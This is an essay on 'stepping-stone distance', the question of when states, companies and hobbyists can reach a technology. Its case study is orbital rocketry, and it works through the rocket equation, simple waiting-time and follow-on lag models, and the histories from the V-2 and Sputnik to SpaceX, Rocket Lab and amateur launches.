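# Stepping-stone distance: when states, companies and hobbyists can reach a new technology, from orbital rockets to AI

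## What it means for a technology to be within reach

A technology is within reach when enough of the results it depends on already exist for somebody to build it with the time and money they have. Much of the knowledge is available to everyone, but some groups have far more time and money than others. A government can therefore be able to build a machine decades before a company can, and a company may be able to build it long before hobbyists can. Anyone who forecasts a technology, including artificial intelligence, has to estimate how soon a capability can exist and how much later poorer groups will have it.

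The gaps between states, companies and hobbyists were wide for orbital rockets. The Soviet Union put the satellite Sputnik into orbit in 1957. SpaceX became the first company to reach orbit with its own liquid-fuelled rocket in September 2008, when Falcon 1 succeeded on its fourth attempt (*SpaceX rocket reaches orbit after fourth attempt*, Physics Today, 2008). Pegasus, an earlier rocket that also had private backing, first flew in 1990 but used solid fuel. Amateurs have reached space, which is usually defined as beginning at an altitude of 100 kilometres, but there are no reports of any reaching orbit.

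Reaching orbit takes much more energy than reaching space. A rocket can reach space by going straight up and falling back, while a satellite has to move sideways fast enough to avoid falling back to the ground. Bathurst (2026), in *Students Design and Build a Rocket to Carry Payloads to Space*, described the third spaceflight by a student team at the University of Southern California, in April 2026. The rocket climbed about 101 kilometres and reached a top speed of about 1.4 kilometres per second. A low orbit takes about 7.8 kilometres per second, or roughly thirty times the kinetic energy per kilogram. Student teams still describe orbit as a goal. TREL, a laboratory at the University of Texas, presents its planned rocket in *Neptune3* as "the next step to collegiate orbit".

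### Stepping stones and the distance between them

A stepping stone is an existing result that a later invention needs. It may be a discovery, a component, a material or a skill. Stepping-stone distance is the number and difficulty of the results still needed to reach a given capability.

"Stepping-stone distance" is a plain description and has no settled use in writing about technology. The closest use is in ecology. Land managers who follow the US Forest Service's *Stepping Stones and Gaps* treat small patches of habitat as stones by which animals and plants move between larger ones. Each species has a limit to the width of gap it will or can cross, and the limit is generally lower for smaller species. The comparison fits technology fairly well, because whether a gap can be crossed depends on who is trying to cross it as well as on its width.

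The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman used the term "adjacent possible" for everything that is one step away from what already exists. Each new thing brings further things within one step, so the adjacent possible grows as people explore it. *The dynamics of correlated novelties* (Tria, Loreto and colleagues, 2013) infers from this that innovations too far ahead of their time cannot take hold, and gives the example of video sharing when home internet connections ran at 14.4 kilobits per second. Someone could have built the website then, but nobody would have waited for the videos, because one minute of modest video, encoded at 500 kilobits per second, would have taken about 35 minutes to download.

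Counting the missing steps is difficult because the count depends on which components are available ready-made. Fink and Teimouri (2019), in *The mathematical structure of innovation*, a combinatorial model of invention, use the satellite navigation system GPS as an example. An engineer who can obtain atomic clocks, satellites and receivers as finished units has three components to combine. Without those units, the same system has at least thirteen. A finished component therefore shortens the distance to every technology that uses it. Fink and Teimouri add that innovators with limited resources lean towards nearby technologies, because these have fewer components they might lack. So the number of steps means little unless we also know how hard each step is and what the innovator can buy off the shelf.

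### Three kinds of distance

Some technologies are distant because the science they need is unknown. Nobody has found the effect they would use, or nobody knows whether it is physically possible. Before physicists discovered nuclear fission in late 1938, they knew of no reaction that could drive an atomic bomb, however much a government might have spent on one.

In other cases the science is known but the engineering is unfinished, as it was for decades in spaceflight. *The origins of liquid fueled rockets* (Launius and Coopersmith, 2025) reports that by 1908 the American physicist Robert Goddard had considered cannon, flywheels, atomic and magnetic propulsion, and solid fuel, and had concluded that only liquid fuel offered a feasible path to orbit. In 1914 he received patents on a liquid-fuelled rocket and on multistage rockets, according to Embry-Riddle's *History of Rockets & Space Flight*,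 so the principles were in print more than forty years before Sputnik. Engineers still had to make pumps, chambers, tanks and guidance that worked together without exploding. The Space Review's *Can the private sector make a breakthrough in space access?*, an essay written after SpaceX's first success, estimates that this took about three decades and probably thousands of trials, counting from when amateurs founded a German rocket society in 1927. The distance to a technology can also change over time. Goddard was right about the solid fuels he knew, but Pegasus later reached orbit on better ones.

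The remaining kind of distance is cost. A working example exists, and the methods may even be public, but the actor can't afford to build the technology. Missing science holds everyone back equally, whereas cost holds back only the actors who lack the money.

These boundaries are not sharp. Somebody who cannot afford the standard rocket may look for a cheaper design, which turns a shortage of money into an engineering problem. A capability also comes in versions. AI Impacts, a research group that studies technological forecasting, observes that the easiest way to make a device work usually ignores practical demands. Theodore Maiman built the first laser while his competitors pursued designs that had clearer practical value but were much harder to get right. The clearest exception the group found is the first nuclear weapon, which had to be usable from the start because of the war. A date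 for "the laser" or "the rocket" is therefore a date for some version of it, and a poor version may be within reach decades before a useful one.

Money probably shortens some kinds of distance more than others. Unfinished engineering looks like the best thing to spend on, because a rich organisation can test twenty engine parts at once. Spending on unknown science is less reliable, because nobody can be sure beforehand which line of research will lead to the answer. Money overcomes the barrier of cost by definition, but an actor without enough money has to wait for the price to fall.

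### States, companies and hobbyists

The total budget matters less than the number of attempts it buys. The Space Review's essay on private spaceflight put a full launch attempt at $50–100 million, so a billion dollars would buy ten to twenty. Most major inventions took hundreds or thousands of trials, according to the same essay. James Watt could afford many trials because he worked on scale models of the steam engine, and the Wright brothers could because their wood and canvas gliders were cheap to repair. A craftsman can compete with a government in fields where a trial costs little, but orbital rocketry has not been one of them.

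States can pay for expensive trials and keep going after many of them fail. The German military funded liquid-fuelled rockets from 1932 until the end of the Second World War. According to The Space Review, the programme took over a decade to produce the V-2, a missile that worked but had little military significance without a warhead such as an atomic bomb. Shareholders would have considered that a poor return. A state also wants a return, but it can accept security or prestige instead of revenue, and the benefit can come from worrying a rival rather than from the project itself. How long a state will wait depends on political limits rather than financial ones.

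A company has to raise money from investors who expect a return. According to the same essay, venture capitalists typically look for one within three to five years and want to see a working prototype before they invest, but in a major breakthrough the prototype is the hard part. Stephen Wurst, who founded a launch company in 1994 after working on a failed American spaceplane, told Discover, in *Private Rockets*, that commercial buyers take no interest in new technology and ask what it will cost. SpaceX nonetheless survived three consecutive failures, a heavy loss for a young firm, before Falcon 1 reached orbit.

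Public money often fills the gap between what investors will tolerate and what a breakthrough needs, which blurs the line between state and company. SpaceX built Falcon 1 with private funds but launched it from a US Army test site. Air & Space's *The Tale of Falcon 1* reports critics' objection that the firm's later work for NASA makes it simply another government contractor under a different form of purchase. The Space Review's essay argued that modern business practices, with their short horizons and demand for proven technology, clash with the way major breakthroughs usually happen, and concluded that private attempts at cheap access to space would probably keep failing. Private firms have since proved that forecast wrong, though with the help of some public money.

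Hobbyists have the least money but, in one respect, the most freedom, because people who want no return cannot make a commercial loss. According to an essay in The Space Review, private clubs built many aeroplanes for the thrill of it in the early years of aviation, alongside the companies, and spacecraft could go the same way. A student engineer on the Californian team cheerfully told Bathurst that they might explode a motor or two while redesigning it. But each failure uses up a season of evenings and most of the club's savings, so even hobbyists who don't mind failing can rarely afford to.

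Hobbyists lack more than money. At a 2012 conference of rocket builders, which The Space Review covered in *Hacking space*, Dave Masten, the founder of a small rocket company, doubted that an all-amateur group could ever reach orbit and pointed to the bureaucracy of launch ranges. Ben Brockert of Armadillo Aerospace, a firm that had started with volunteers, said it is hard to keep volunteers doing boring work such as applying for launch permits. Armadillo's first full-time hire was the person who handled regulators. Paul Breed, who built rockets with his son, was more optimistic. He thought a group of fewer than ten people, perhaps fewer than five, could build an orbital vehicle, and said he would not have believed that five years earlier. Fourteen years later, no such group has done it, but that does not show he was wrong about the engineering.

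Some actors move from one category to another before they reach a technology. Peter Beck started as a hobbyist and reached orbit through a company. He taught himself rocketry in New Zealand while working for an appliance maker, and founded Rocket Lab in 2006. According to *獨自在世界盡頭打造火箭！他靠自學 12年內成功部署3顆衛星* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, he had US$300,000 from one investor and the equivalent of two and a half staff when his first rocket passed 100 kilometres in 2009. The money ran out, and a small contract from the American defence research agency DARPA kept the firm going. Rocket Lab raised US$5 million in 2013 and reached orbit in 2018.

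### Two simple models

Two small formulas make these ideas easier to reason about. They are illustrations with round numbers, chosen to show how the pieces interact rather than fitted to data.

The first formula concerns the wait until a capability exists at all. Suppose that some number of steps are missing and that each would take T years at ordinary effort. Let m be the multiple of ordinary effort that somebody applies, and let a be a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how well effort buys speed on that step. The step then takes T/m^a years, and the whole wait is the sum over the missing steps:

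waiting time = T₁/m^a₁ + T₂/m^a₂ + T₃/m^a₃ + …

Doubling the effort halves the time if a is 1 and makes no difference if a is 0. Halving the time takes four times the effort at a = 0.5 and 1,024 times the effort at a = 0.1. The table covers three missing steps of eight years each, for a rich programme, an ordinary one and a poor one.

| How well effort buys speed | Ordinary effort | 100 times the effort | One hundredth of the effort |
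|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5 on all three steps | 24 years | 2.4 years | 240 years |
| a = 0.1 on all three steps | 24 years | about 15 years | about 38 years |
| a = 0.5 on two steps, 0.1 on one | 24 years | about 6.6 years | about 173 years |

With a hundred times the ordinary effort (bottom row), the two responsive steps take less than a year each, but the stubborn one still takes five years, about three quarters of the total. Ten thousand times the ordinary effort only halves the total again, to about 3.3 years. A programme facing one such stubborn step will look stalled however much it spends.

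Finishing sooner also raises the total cost. An actor that puts in a hundred times the effort per year and finishes in a tenth of the time pays ten times as much overall. If a is 0.1 throughout, it pays about 63 times as much to save nine years. Only an actor that cares a great deal about the date will pay that, which is one reason such programmes cluster around wars and rivalries. In the right-hand column, where extra effort saves little time, poor actors lose little, taking 38 years instead of 24. Rich actors can gain large leads only when more money substantially speeds up the steps.

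The second formula concerns the follow-on lag, the years between the first actor reaching a capability and a poorer kind of actor reaching it. Suppose the cost of the capability halves every h years after its first appearance, and that the follower has 1/R of the leader's budget. The follower can afford it once the cost has fallen by a factor of R. That takes log₂(R) halvings, so

follow-on lag = h × log₂(R).

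When R = 100, cost must halve about 6.6 times before the follower can afford the technology. That takes about 66 years if cost halves every ten years, and 6.6 years if it halves every year. The wait is proportional to the halving time but grows only with the logarithm of the budget ratio, so making the follower ten times poorer adds about 3.3 halvings. Two technologies with the same budget ratio can therefore spread at very different speeds.

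The N-Prize is a real example of an extreme R. Paul Dear, a biologist at Cambridge, offered it in 2008 to anyone who put a satellite of a few grams into orbit for less than £1,000 (about US$1,600). It drew over thirty teams in three years and closed after Dear's death in 2020. A conventional launch attempt costs $50–100 million, so R is roughly 30,000 to 60,000, or 15 to 16 halvings. At ten years per halving, that would take about 150 years. This overstates the contestants' R, because a satellite of a few grams does not need a conventional rocket. A follower who accepts a smaller version of a technology faces a smaller R.

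### What the models leave out

The first formula adds up the steps, which assumes that each must wait for the one before. If three teams could work on the three steps at once, the wait at ordinary effort would be eight years instead of 24. The formula also assumes a known list of missing steps, which an inventor seldom has. According to The Space Review, Jack Parsons, who developed rockets to help heavy aircraft take off, spent most of a decade on solid fuels based on black powder, nearly all of them failures, until he thought of mixing asphalt with potassium perchlorate. A plan drawn up at the start would not have included asphalt. T can also change, because people working on something else may supply a missing part. The value of a may change as effort grows, since the tenth laboratory on a problem may help more than the thousandth.

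Costs keep falling only while people keep building, buying and improving the technology, though the second formula treats the fall as automatic. Budgets also change. Rocket Lab's grew from $300,000 to $5 million in a single round of fundraising, which had the same effect as halving the cost about four times. The leader's success also helps those behind, because it shows them that the technology can be built and roughly how, though secrecy can reduce that advantage.

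Neither formula accounts for permission. In 1975 the German engineer Lutz Kayser started Otrag, a private project to build an orbital rocket by clustering very cheap rockets together. According to HobbySpace, the project eventually collapsed under political pressure, and rocket builders still borrow from its design. The formulas also leave out motive, although an actor may have the means to build a technology for decades and no reason to do it.

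The hardest question is what determines the values of T, a and h, and people who study invention disagree about it. Some think open exploration sets the date, because many actors pursuing different aims produce stepping stones that nobody aiming straight at the target would have known to look for. Others think a concentrated programme, in which one organisation spends heavily to reach a named target by a set date, can produce the missing results itself and bring a capability forward by years or decades. A third group thinks inventions come when they are due, whoever makes them, and cites the many cases in which two or more people independently made the same invention at about the same time.

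## When states, companies and amateurs reached space and orbit

Lifting one kilogram to an altitude of 100 kilometres takes about 1 megajoule (MJ) of energy. Putting it into a low orbit takes about 32 MJ, of which 30 go into sideways speed and 2 into height. These amounts are small, as a litre of petrol also releases about 32 MJ when it burns. But a rocket has to carry its own propellant (the fuel and the oxygen to burn it), and it uses most of that propellant to push the rest.

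### The physics of reaching orbit

A rocket moves forward by throwing exhaust backwards. If a rocket of mass m throws out a small mass dm at an exhaust speed v, it gains speed equal to v × dm/m. Adding up these gains between the full mass m₀ and the empty mass m₁ gives the rocket equation:

gain in speed = v × ln(m₀/m₁), or m₀/m₁ = e^(gain in speed ÷ v).

The mass ratio m₀/m₁ is how many times heavier the rocket is full than empty. A hop to 100 kilometres needs a speed gain of about 2 kilometres per second. Coasting up to that height takes 1.4 of this, and the rest makes up for air resistance and gravity while the engine burns. Orbit needs about 9.4, with 7.8 for the orbital speed and 1.6 for losses. The table gives the mass ratios for three exhaust speeds. Alcohol and liquid oxygen gave about 2 kilometres per second in the German V-2 missile, kerosene and liquid oxygen give about 3, and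 hydrogen engines reach about 4.4 in a vacuum.

| | Exhaust at 2 km/s | Exhaust at 3 km/s | Exhaust at 4.4 km/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hop to space (2 km/s) | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Orbit in one stage (9.4 km/s) | 110 | 23 | 8.5 |
| Orbit in two equal stages, ratio for each | 10.5 | 4.8 | 2.9 |

A rocket with an exhaust speed of 3 kilometres per second must weigh about twice as much full as empty to reach space. Builders can achieve that ratio with thick metal and a simple motor. A single-stage orbital rocket with the same exhaust speed must weigh 23 times as much full as empty, which leaves 4.4% of the launch mass for the tanks, engines, electronics and satellite together. No rocket has reached orbit from Earth in one stage.

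Staging makes the problem manageable because a rocket that drops its empty first stage no longer has to accelerate that stage's tanks and engines. If two stages each supply half the speed, each needs a mass ratio of only 4.8. But the stages have to separate cleanly, and the upper engine has to light high above the ground. American engineers practised this between 1948 and 1950 by launching eight Bumper rockets, each a captured V-2 with a small second rocket on its nose. On the R-7, the missile that launched Sputnik, Soviet engineers avoided lighting engines in flight by lighting them all on the ground, but the rocket still had to drop its four side boosters on the way up.

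Staging helps only if the structure is light. If tanks and engines make up 10% of each stage's fuelled mass, a two-stage rocket with an exhaust speed of 3 kilometres per second can put about 1.5% of its launch mass into orbit. If they make up 15%, the payload falls to about 0.5%, and at 20% a ten-tonne rocket could carry little more than a kilogram. Excluding the warhead, structure made up about 24% of the V-2's fuelled mass. A two-stage rocket built that heavily could not have put any payload into orbit, even with the better propellant.

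Rockets can save weight by using a pump to feed propellant into the engine, which lets the tanks be thin. The V-2's pump, which ran on steam from hydrogen peroxide, delivered about 125 litres of propellant a second. Most amateur liquid-fuelled rockets still use gas pressure to push the propellant in. This is much simpler, but the tanks must be strong enough to hold the pressure.

Reaching orbit also requires accurate steering. A rocket fired straight up to 100 kilometres still reaches 98 if it is 1% too slow, but a satellite that enters a 200-kilometre orbit 1% too slowly falls back to Earth. If the satellite's speed is right but its direction is one degree off, the low point of its orbit drops to about 85 kilometres, where the air brings it down. A rocket going straight up can rely on fins, but fins don't work where there is almost no air, so an orbital rocket needs gyroscopes to sense its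 direction and a way to turn its thrust. The V-2 had gyroscopes, a simple analogue computer and four graphite vanes in the exhaust.

Staging, light structures and guidance are therefore separate stepping stones. A group can reach space without fully mastering any of them, so the altitude its rocket reaches is a poor measure of how close the group is to orbit.

### Private pioneers and the German army

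Private money paid for most of the early work on liquid-fuelled rockets in the United States. Robert Goddard flew the first one on 16 March 1926. *The Long Space Age* (MacDonald, 2018), a set of slides by a NASA economist, lists his funding by year, which totalled $447,057 between 1917 and 1943. The Army gave him $25,000 in 1918, and the rest of the military money came in 1942 and 1943. In between, his funding came from Clark University, the Smithsonian Institution, the Carnegie Institution and, above all, the Guggenheim family's mining fortune, which supplied $191,500.

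Whether Goddard's funding was mainly private depends on how one adjusts for time. In the dollars of the day, slightly more than half was military. The private money came earlier, so its share rises to 57% when MacDonald adjusts for wages and 65% when he adjusts for the size of the economy. Salter (2017), reviewing MacDonald's book *The Long Space Age*, accepts that most of the money was private but thinks Goddard is the part of the story that fits a thesis of private initiative least easily. Goddard had no military support during the two decades when he made most of his rocket flights.

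In Germany, the Verein für Raumschiffahrt (VfR), an amateur rocket society founded in 1927, tested small liquid-fuelled rockets on disused army land in Berlin. One member was a student named Wernher von Braun. Dornberger (1963), who as an artillery officer arranged the army's support for von Braun, recalled that the early rocket builders lacked only a sponsor with money. He argued that the rocket had to begin as a weapon, as he thought the aeroplane had, because nobody would have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it otherwise. Dornberger ran the army's programme and had an interest in saying so, but the German army did provide more money than Goddard had. Goddard's team and von Braun's each reached heights of two or three kilometres in the 1930s. According to MacDonald, a 2.3-kilometre flight brought Goddard only encouragement to go higher on the same budget, while a comparable German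 flight in 1934 led to the support that built the army's research centre at Peenemünde.

By late 1941 the engineers at Peenemünde had the main technologies of the V-2: a large liquid-fuelled engine, supersonic aerodynamics, gyroscopic guidance and control vanes in the exhaust. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2018), a V-2 reached 85 kilometres in 1942, twice the 42.3 kilometres reached by the German Paris gun in 1918, and another reached 174.6 kilometres in 1944. The 1944 flight, a vertical test in June, was the first to reach space.

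The factory price of a V-2 was about 100,000 Reichsmarks in January 1944 and half that by March 1945. Germany built around 6,000, so production probably cost between 300 and 600 million Reichsmarks, not counting the research centre. At the official exchange rate of about 2.5 Reichsmarks to the dollar, which is only a rough guide for wartime Germany, all the money Goddard received in his career would have bought eleven missiles at the earlier price. The price also doesn't reflect the factory's use of forced labour. About 12,000 forced labourers and concentration camp prisoners died producing the missiles, and V-2 attacks killed an estimated 9,000 people.

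### From the R-7 to Sputnik

After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union both took V-2 hardware and German engineers and started with long-range missiles. A missile that can cross an ocean must reach roughly 7 kilometres per second, close to the 7.8 needed for orbit.

Sergei Korolev's design bureau built the R-7 to carry a thermonuclear warhead to the United States. Its designers expected the warhead to weigh over five tonnes, which made the R-7 far larger than later missiles with lighter warheads. Sputnik weighed 84 kilograms. The R-7's central stage weighed about 7.5 tonnes empty, so replacing the warhead with Sputnik cut the final mass from about 13 tonnes to 7.6. By the rocket equation, with an exhaust speed of 3 kilometres per second, this added roughly 1.6 kilometres per second, more than the gap between the missile's speed and orbital speed. The R-7 made its first successful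 long-range flight in August 1957 and launched Sputnik six weeks later, on 4 October.

The satellite was therefore a by-product of a weapon, and its extra cost was small. It is hard to say when a state would have reached orbit if it had wanted only a satellite. In a 1946 study cited by MacDonald, RAND, an American research organisation, already expected the first country with a satellite to be recognised as the world's leader in military and scientific technique. The United States had the study, the V-2s and von Braun, but did not launch a satellite until January 1958. It could have tried earlier, but it gave satellites a low priority until the Soviet Union had one.

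### Companies reach orbit

Companies had built rockets for governments since the 1940s, so "the first company in space" here means the first to fly its own rocket with private money. Space Services, a Texan firm, did this in September 1982, when its Conestoga I rose to about 300 kilometres and fell back into the sea. The company's first rocket, which used liquid fuel, had exploded on its pad in 1981. For Conestoga I, it bought a motor that the US Air Force had paid to develop, the second stage of a surplus Minuteman nuclear missile.

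Pegasus, which Orbital Sciences developed with the propulsion firm Hercules, reached orbit in April 1990. It had three solid-fuelled stages and a wing, and it launched from under a NASA B-52 bomber. Treating SpaceX's liquid-fuelled Falcon 1 as the first company rocket to reach orbit would make the date 18 years later.

Rocket Lab reached orbit with Electron in January 2018. The pumps in Electron's engines are driven by battery-powered electric motors, which are simpler than the turbines in larger rockets and had become practical because batteries had improved for other uses. China opened its space industry to private capital in 2014. iSpace reached orbit in July 2019 with the solid-fuelled Hyperbola-1, and Galactic Energy did so in November 2020. In July 2023 LandSpace's Zhuque-2 became the first methane-fuelled rocket to reach orbit, ahead of any built by a state or another company.

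New entrants' first orbital attempts still vary widely in outcome. Blue Origin's New Glenn reached orbit on its first flight, in January 2025, and LandSpace's larger Zhuque-3 did the same in December, although its booster crashed while trying to land. Between those two flights, the German firm Isar Aerospace lost its first rocket after about half a minute, and the first rocket of Australia's Gilmour Space flew for about 14 seconds. The richest company has not always been the quickest. Jeff Bezos founded Blue Origin in 2000, two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX. According to MacDonald's slides, Bezos's funding was around $1 billion by 2018, and Musk's founding stake in SpaceX was around $100 million. SpaceX still reached orbit 16 years sooner, partly because Blue Origin worked on a suborbital tourist rocket first.

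### What Falcon 9 cost

The best evidence on whether companies can build rockets more cheaply than states comes from Falcon 9, SpaceX's second rocket, which first flew in 2010. In *Statement on Launch Costs from SpaceX CEO Elon Musk*, Musk wrote that developing it took four and a half years and cost just over $300 million. According to a NASA report quoted in Zapata's *An Assessment of Cost Improvements in the NASA COTS/CRS Program*, SpaceX spent another $90 million or so on Falcon 1, some of which helped develop Falcon 9, and NASA had verified both figures.

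NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) estimated what Falcon 9 would have cost the agency. NASA put the rocket's weights and technical details into a cost model based on earlier government projects. The model gave $3,977 million for NASA's traditional methods and $1,695 million with inputs adjusted for a more commercial approach. People who say SpaceX was ten times cheaper than NASA usually rely on the higher figure.

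NASA then visited SpaceX and corrected the inputs. NASA had underestimated how much of Falcon 9 came from Falcon 1 or was off-the-shelf hardware, and had counted some structural weight as electronics, which cost much more in the model. The revised estimate for a traditional contract, in which the government pays the contractor's costs plus a fee, was $1,383 million. That is about a third of the original figure and 3.5 to 5 times what SpaceX reported, so the tenfold saving was largely the result of errors in the inputs.

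For a fixed-price contract with little oversight, the revised model gave $443 million, close to SpaceX's actual spending. NASA made the estimate after seeing SpaceX's data, so it is weaker evidence for the model than the close match suggests. About half of the $940 million gap between the two contracts comes from leaving the contractor's fee, programme support and a reserve for overruns out of the fixed-price figure. The other half reflects assumptions about oversight, changing requirements and the team's efficiency. SpaceX attributed its low spending to having a small workforce and doing most of the work itself, because it estimated that each dollar of subcontracted work really cost three to five dollars.

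If costs halved every ten years, a four- to fivefold saving would bring a technology forward by about two decades. But this saving came from a way of organising the work that a firm could use in 2006 partly because so much hardware already existed. Musk described Falcon 9 as starting from a blank sheet, which is hard to reconcile with NASA's finding that it reused Falcon 1 parts and included bought-in components.

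### Amateurs in space

The Civilian Space eXploration Team (CSXT), an American group of about thirty people with corporate sponsors, formed in 1995 and reached space on 17 May 2004 with its sixth rocket, GoFast. The rocket rose to 116 kilometres, with a top speed of 1.5 kilometres per second. The team's first rocket blew up just above the ground, the second worked but reached only 20 kilometres, and the upper stage of the third failed to light. Wind tore a fin off the fourth at 13.7 kilometres, and the motor of the fifth burned through its casing after three seconds.

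A student team followed fifteen years later, in April 2019, when students at the University of Southern California flew a rocket to an estimated 104 kilometres. The loss of satellite positioning data left about a one-in-ten chance that it had fallen short of space. Their laboratory set the present amateur altitude record of 143 kilometres in October 2024. In April 2025, 21 years after a sponsored team of thirty reached space, Ethan Kosoof of New Zealand reached 122 kilometres with a two-stage rocket that he designed and paid for himself. A team helped him at the launch. His next rocket, in April 2026, reached about 1.8 kilometres per second, the fastest amateur flight so far.

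Kosoof's rocket reached less than a quarter of orbital speed, and had about a nineteenth of the kinetic energy per kilogram of a rocket in orbit. All of these rockets burned solid propellant, so their builders didn't have to deal with pumps, valves and very cold liquids. The altitude record for amateur liquid-fuelled rockets is much lower. Students at the University of Waterloo in Canada set it in August 2026, at 19.4 kilometres. Solid-fuel rockets can reach orbit, as Pegasus did, but amateurs would still have to move from firing a rocket straight up to building a guided, multi-stage one.

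Copenhagen Suborbitals, a Danish group founded in 2008 and run by about sixty volunteers, wants to send one of its members above 100 kilometres. In 2013 it flew what may have been the first guided amateur rocket. Its Nexø II, which had a liquid-fuelled engine cooled by its own fuel, reached about 6.5 kilometres in 2018. The group is far behind the Californian students in altitude, but it has built more of the equipment an orbital rocket needs. Progress has been slow. The group abandoned one large engine after a fire in 2014, gave up on its replacement because of manufacturing problems, and chose a cluster of smaller engines for its crewed rocket.

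There are no reports of amateurs attempting an orbital launch. Hobbyists are most likely to reach orbit by forming a company. Interstellar Technologies, in Japan, grew out of a group of rocket enthusiasts. Its first two rockets failed, but in May 2019 the third, MOMO-3, reached about 113 kilometres, becoming the first private Japanese rocket in space. The firm then turned to an orbital rocket called Zero, with outside investors and government support. By the time it reaches orbit, if it does, it will have been a company for many years, as Rocket Lab had been.

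### The legal limit on amateur rockets

American law makes this kind of change almost unavoidable. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates rocket launches in the United States. Its handbook for air traffic staff, *Amateur Rocket and Commercial Space Operations*, defines an amateur rocket as an uncrewed one that cannot rise above 150 kilometres and has a total impulse (thrust multiplied by burning time) of no more than 889,600 newton-seconds. The FAA's guide for applicants, *Amateur Rockets*, adds that the launch must be suborbital.

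That last condition, that the flight be suborbital, rules out orbital launches. The altitude limit alone would nearly rule them out, because a satellite orbiting at 150 kilometres meets enough air to fall within about a day.

In theory, a rocket within the American impulse limit could reach orbit. At an exhaust speed of 3 kilometres per second, the limit allows almost 300 kilograms of propellant. If structure made up a tenth of each stage's mass, a two-stage rocket with that much propellant would weigh about 335 kilograms and could put 5 kilograms into orbit. In practice, a small rocket has proportionally heavier parts and loses more speed to air resistance. The smallest rocket ever to reach orbit, Japan's SS-520-5, weighed about 2.6 tonnes and carried a 3-kilogram satellite in 2018. Its impulse was roughly six times the American limit, while Kosoof's 2026 rocket used about 6% of the limit.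 Amateurs are much closer to the altitude limit, and the Californian record was only 7 kilometres below it.

An American volunteer group could legally build an orbital rocket and apply for a licence to launch it, but it would have to meet the same requirements as a launch company. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal rules, puts uncrewed rockets outside the amateur class under the same chapter as commercial launches. The Danish maritime authority refused to let Copenhagen Suborbitals launch from the North Sea, so the group uses a floating platform in a Baltic firing range.

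No amateur group has reached orbit, partly because of how "amateur" is defined. A group that raises the money, hires someone to deal with regulators and obtains a commercial licence is no longer amateur in most important ways.

### The dates side by side

The table counts years from the first state to reach the same place: June 1944 for space and October 1957 for orbit.

| Date | Rocket | Who flew it | Reached | Years after the first state |
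|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1944 | V-2 | German army | Space | – |
| October 1957 | R-7 | Soviet Union | Orbit | – |
| September 1982 | Conestoga I | Company, with a surplus missile motor | Space | 38 |
| April 1990 | Pegasus | Company, solid fuel | Orbit | 33 |
| May 2004 | GoFast | Amateur team | Space | 60 |
| September 2008 | Falcon 1 | Company, own liquid-fuelled rocket | Orbit | 51 |
| January 2018 | Electron | Company that a hobbyist founded | Orbit | 60 |
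| April 2019 | Traveler IV | Students | Space | 75 |
| May 2019 | MOMO-3 | Company that grew from a hobby group | Space | 75 |
| July 2019 | Hyperbola-1 | Chinese company | Orbit | 62 |
| January 2025 | New Glenn | Company | Orbit | 67 |
| Not yet, as of October 2026 | – | Amateurs | Orbit | At least 69 |

The follow-on lag for companies was 38 years to space but only 33 to orbit, although orbit is far harder. Demand explains this better than cost and difficulty alone. Satellite owners would pay for a place in orbit, but few customers would pay for a private rocket flight that went up and came back down. American policy also gave companies little reason to try for some of those 33 years. In the early 1980s, NASA's Space Shuttle carried commercial satellites at subsidised prices. Congress passed a law to license private launches in 1984. The government took most commercial satellites off the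 Shuttle after the Challenger disaster in 1986, and Pegasus flew four years later.

Amateurs had a motive throughout, but their lag is hard to interpret because the group changed. The amateurs of 2004 had better materials than those of the 1930s, along with cheap electronics and sponsors. Sixty years is also only the time it took one well-organised team to succeed first. The lag is longer for most hobbyists, and most may never reach space.

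### What later actors inherited

Companies and amateurs started further along than the German army had, because they inherited results that states had paid for. The lags in the table therefore do not show how long either would have taken alone.

Companies and amateurs drew on hardware, research and experience from government programs. Conestoga I used a missile stage, and NASA supplied the aircraft that carried Pegasus. GoFast burned a solid propellant based on ammonium perchlorate, a type of propellant that grew out of Jack Parsons's wartime perchlorate work for the American military. Tom Mueller, who led the design of SpaceX's first engines, had worked at TRW, which built the descent engine for the Apollo lunar lander.

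Launch sites and customers mattered as much. Musk's statement lists SpaceX launch sites at Vandenberg, Cape Canaveral and Kwajalein, all on or beside existing government ranges. Rocket Lab, by contrast, built its own range in New Zealand. Government customers paid for development as well as launches. According to Zapata, NASA gave SpaceX $396 million between 2006 and 2011 towards Falcon 9 and its Dragon spacecraft, and the company put in $454 million, so NASA's share was 47%. Private demand has since grown, but SpaceX had to survive until it did. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Space* counts about 1,000 active satellites in 2014 and around 10,000 in 2024.

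States also built on the work of others. Von Braun learned from the VfR and from Hermann Oberth, whose 1923 book had inspired many VfR members, and he used Goddard's published designs in his own rockets. The V-2 came from a concentrated programme, but that programme started from the work of hobbyists and a university professor. States could also hold others back. The German army took on von Braun when he was a student and classified his doctoral thesis, which stayed secret until 1960. The Shuttle's subsidised prices discouraged private launch companies. Without state programmes, there would have been fewer stepping stones, but the remaining ones might have been easier for everyone to use.

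MacDonald's work on private funding before 1957 is the best evidence on what might have happened in such a world. He collected the cost of 40 American observatories and endowments from 1820 to 1940 and found that private donors supplied 96.6% of the money. The Lick Observatory in California, begun in 1876, took the same share of the economy as about $1.5 billion would have in 2015, and the Palomar Observatory took the equivalent of $1.2 billion. By that measure, rich Americans were already paying for projects on the scale of Blue Origin in the nineteenth century. If the costs are adjusted by wages instead, Lick comes to $188 million and Palomar to $386 million, both still more than the cost of Falcon 1.

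So private money was available, but little of it went to rockets. Goddard's funding over his whole career, including the military part, came to about $73 million by the first measure and $21 million by the second. Donors probably preferred telescopes because they knew what a telescope would do. A larger one improved on something that already worked, and it would carry the donor's name. Rockets had no such track record. Donors might have paid more once somebody had reached a few hundred kilometres, but reaching that height was the expensive part.

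MacDonald does not claim that private patrons would have reached orbit. He notes that robotic and human spaceflight came only with public funding, which was, and remains, at least ten to a hundred times larger than private funding. His evidence makes a private route to orbit more plausible than the usual history suggests, but it does not show when that would have happened. A patron as generous as the donors behind the Lick and Palomar observatories could have paid for many more of Goddard's tests. It is much less clear that anyone would have kept paying if the rockets were still exploding after twenty years.

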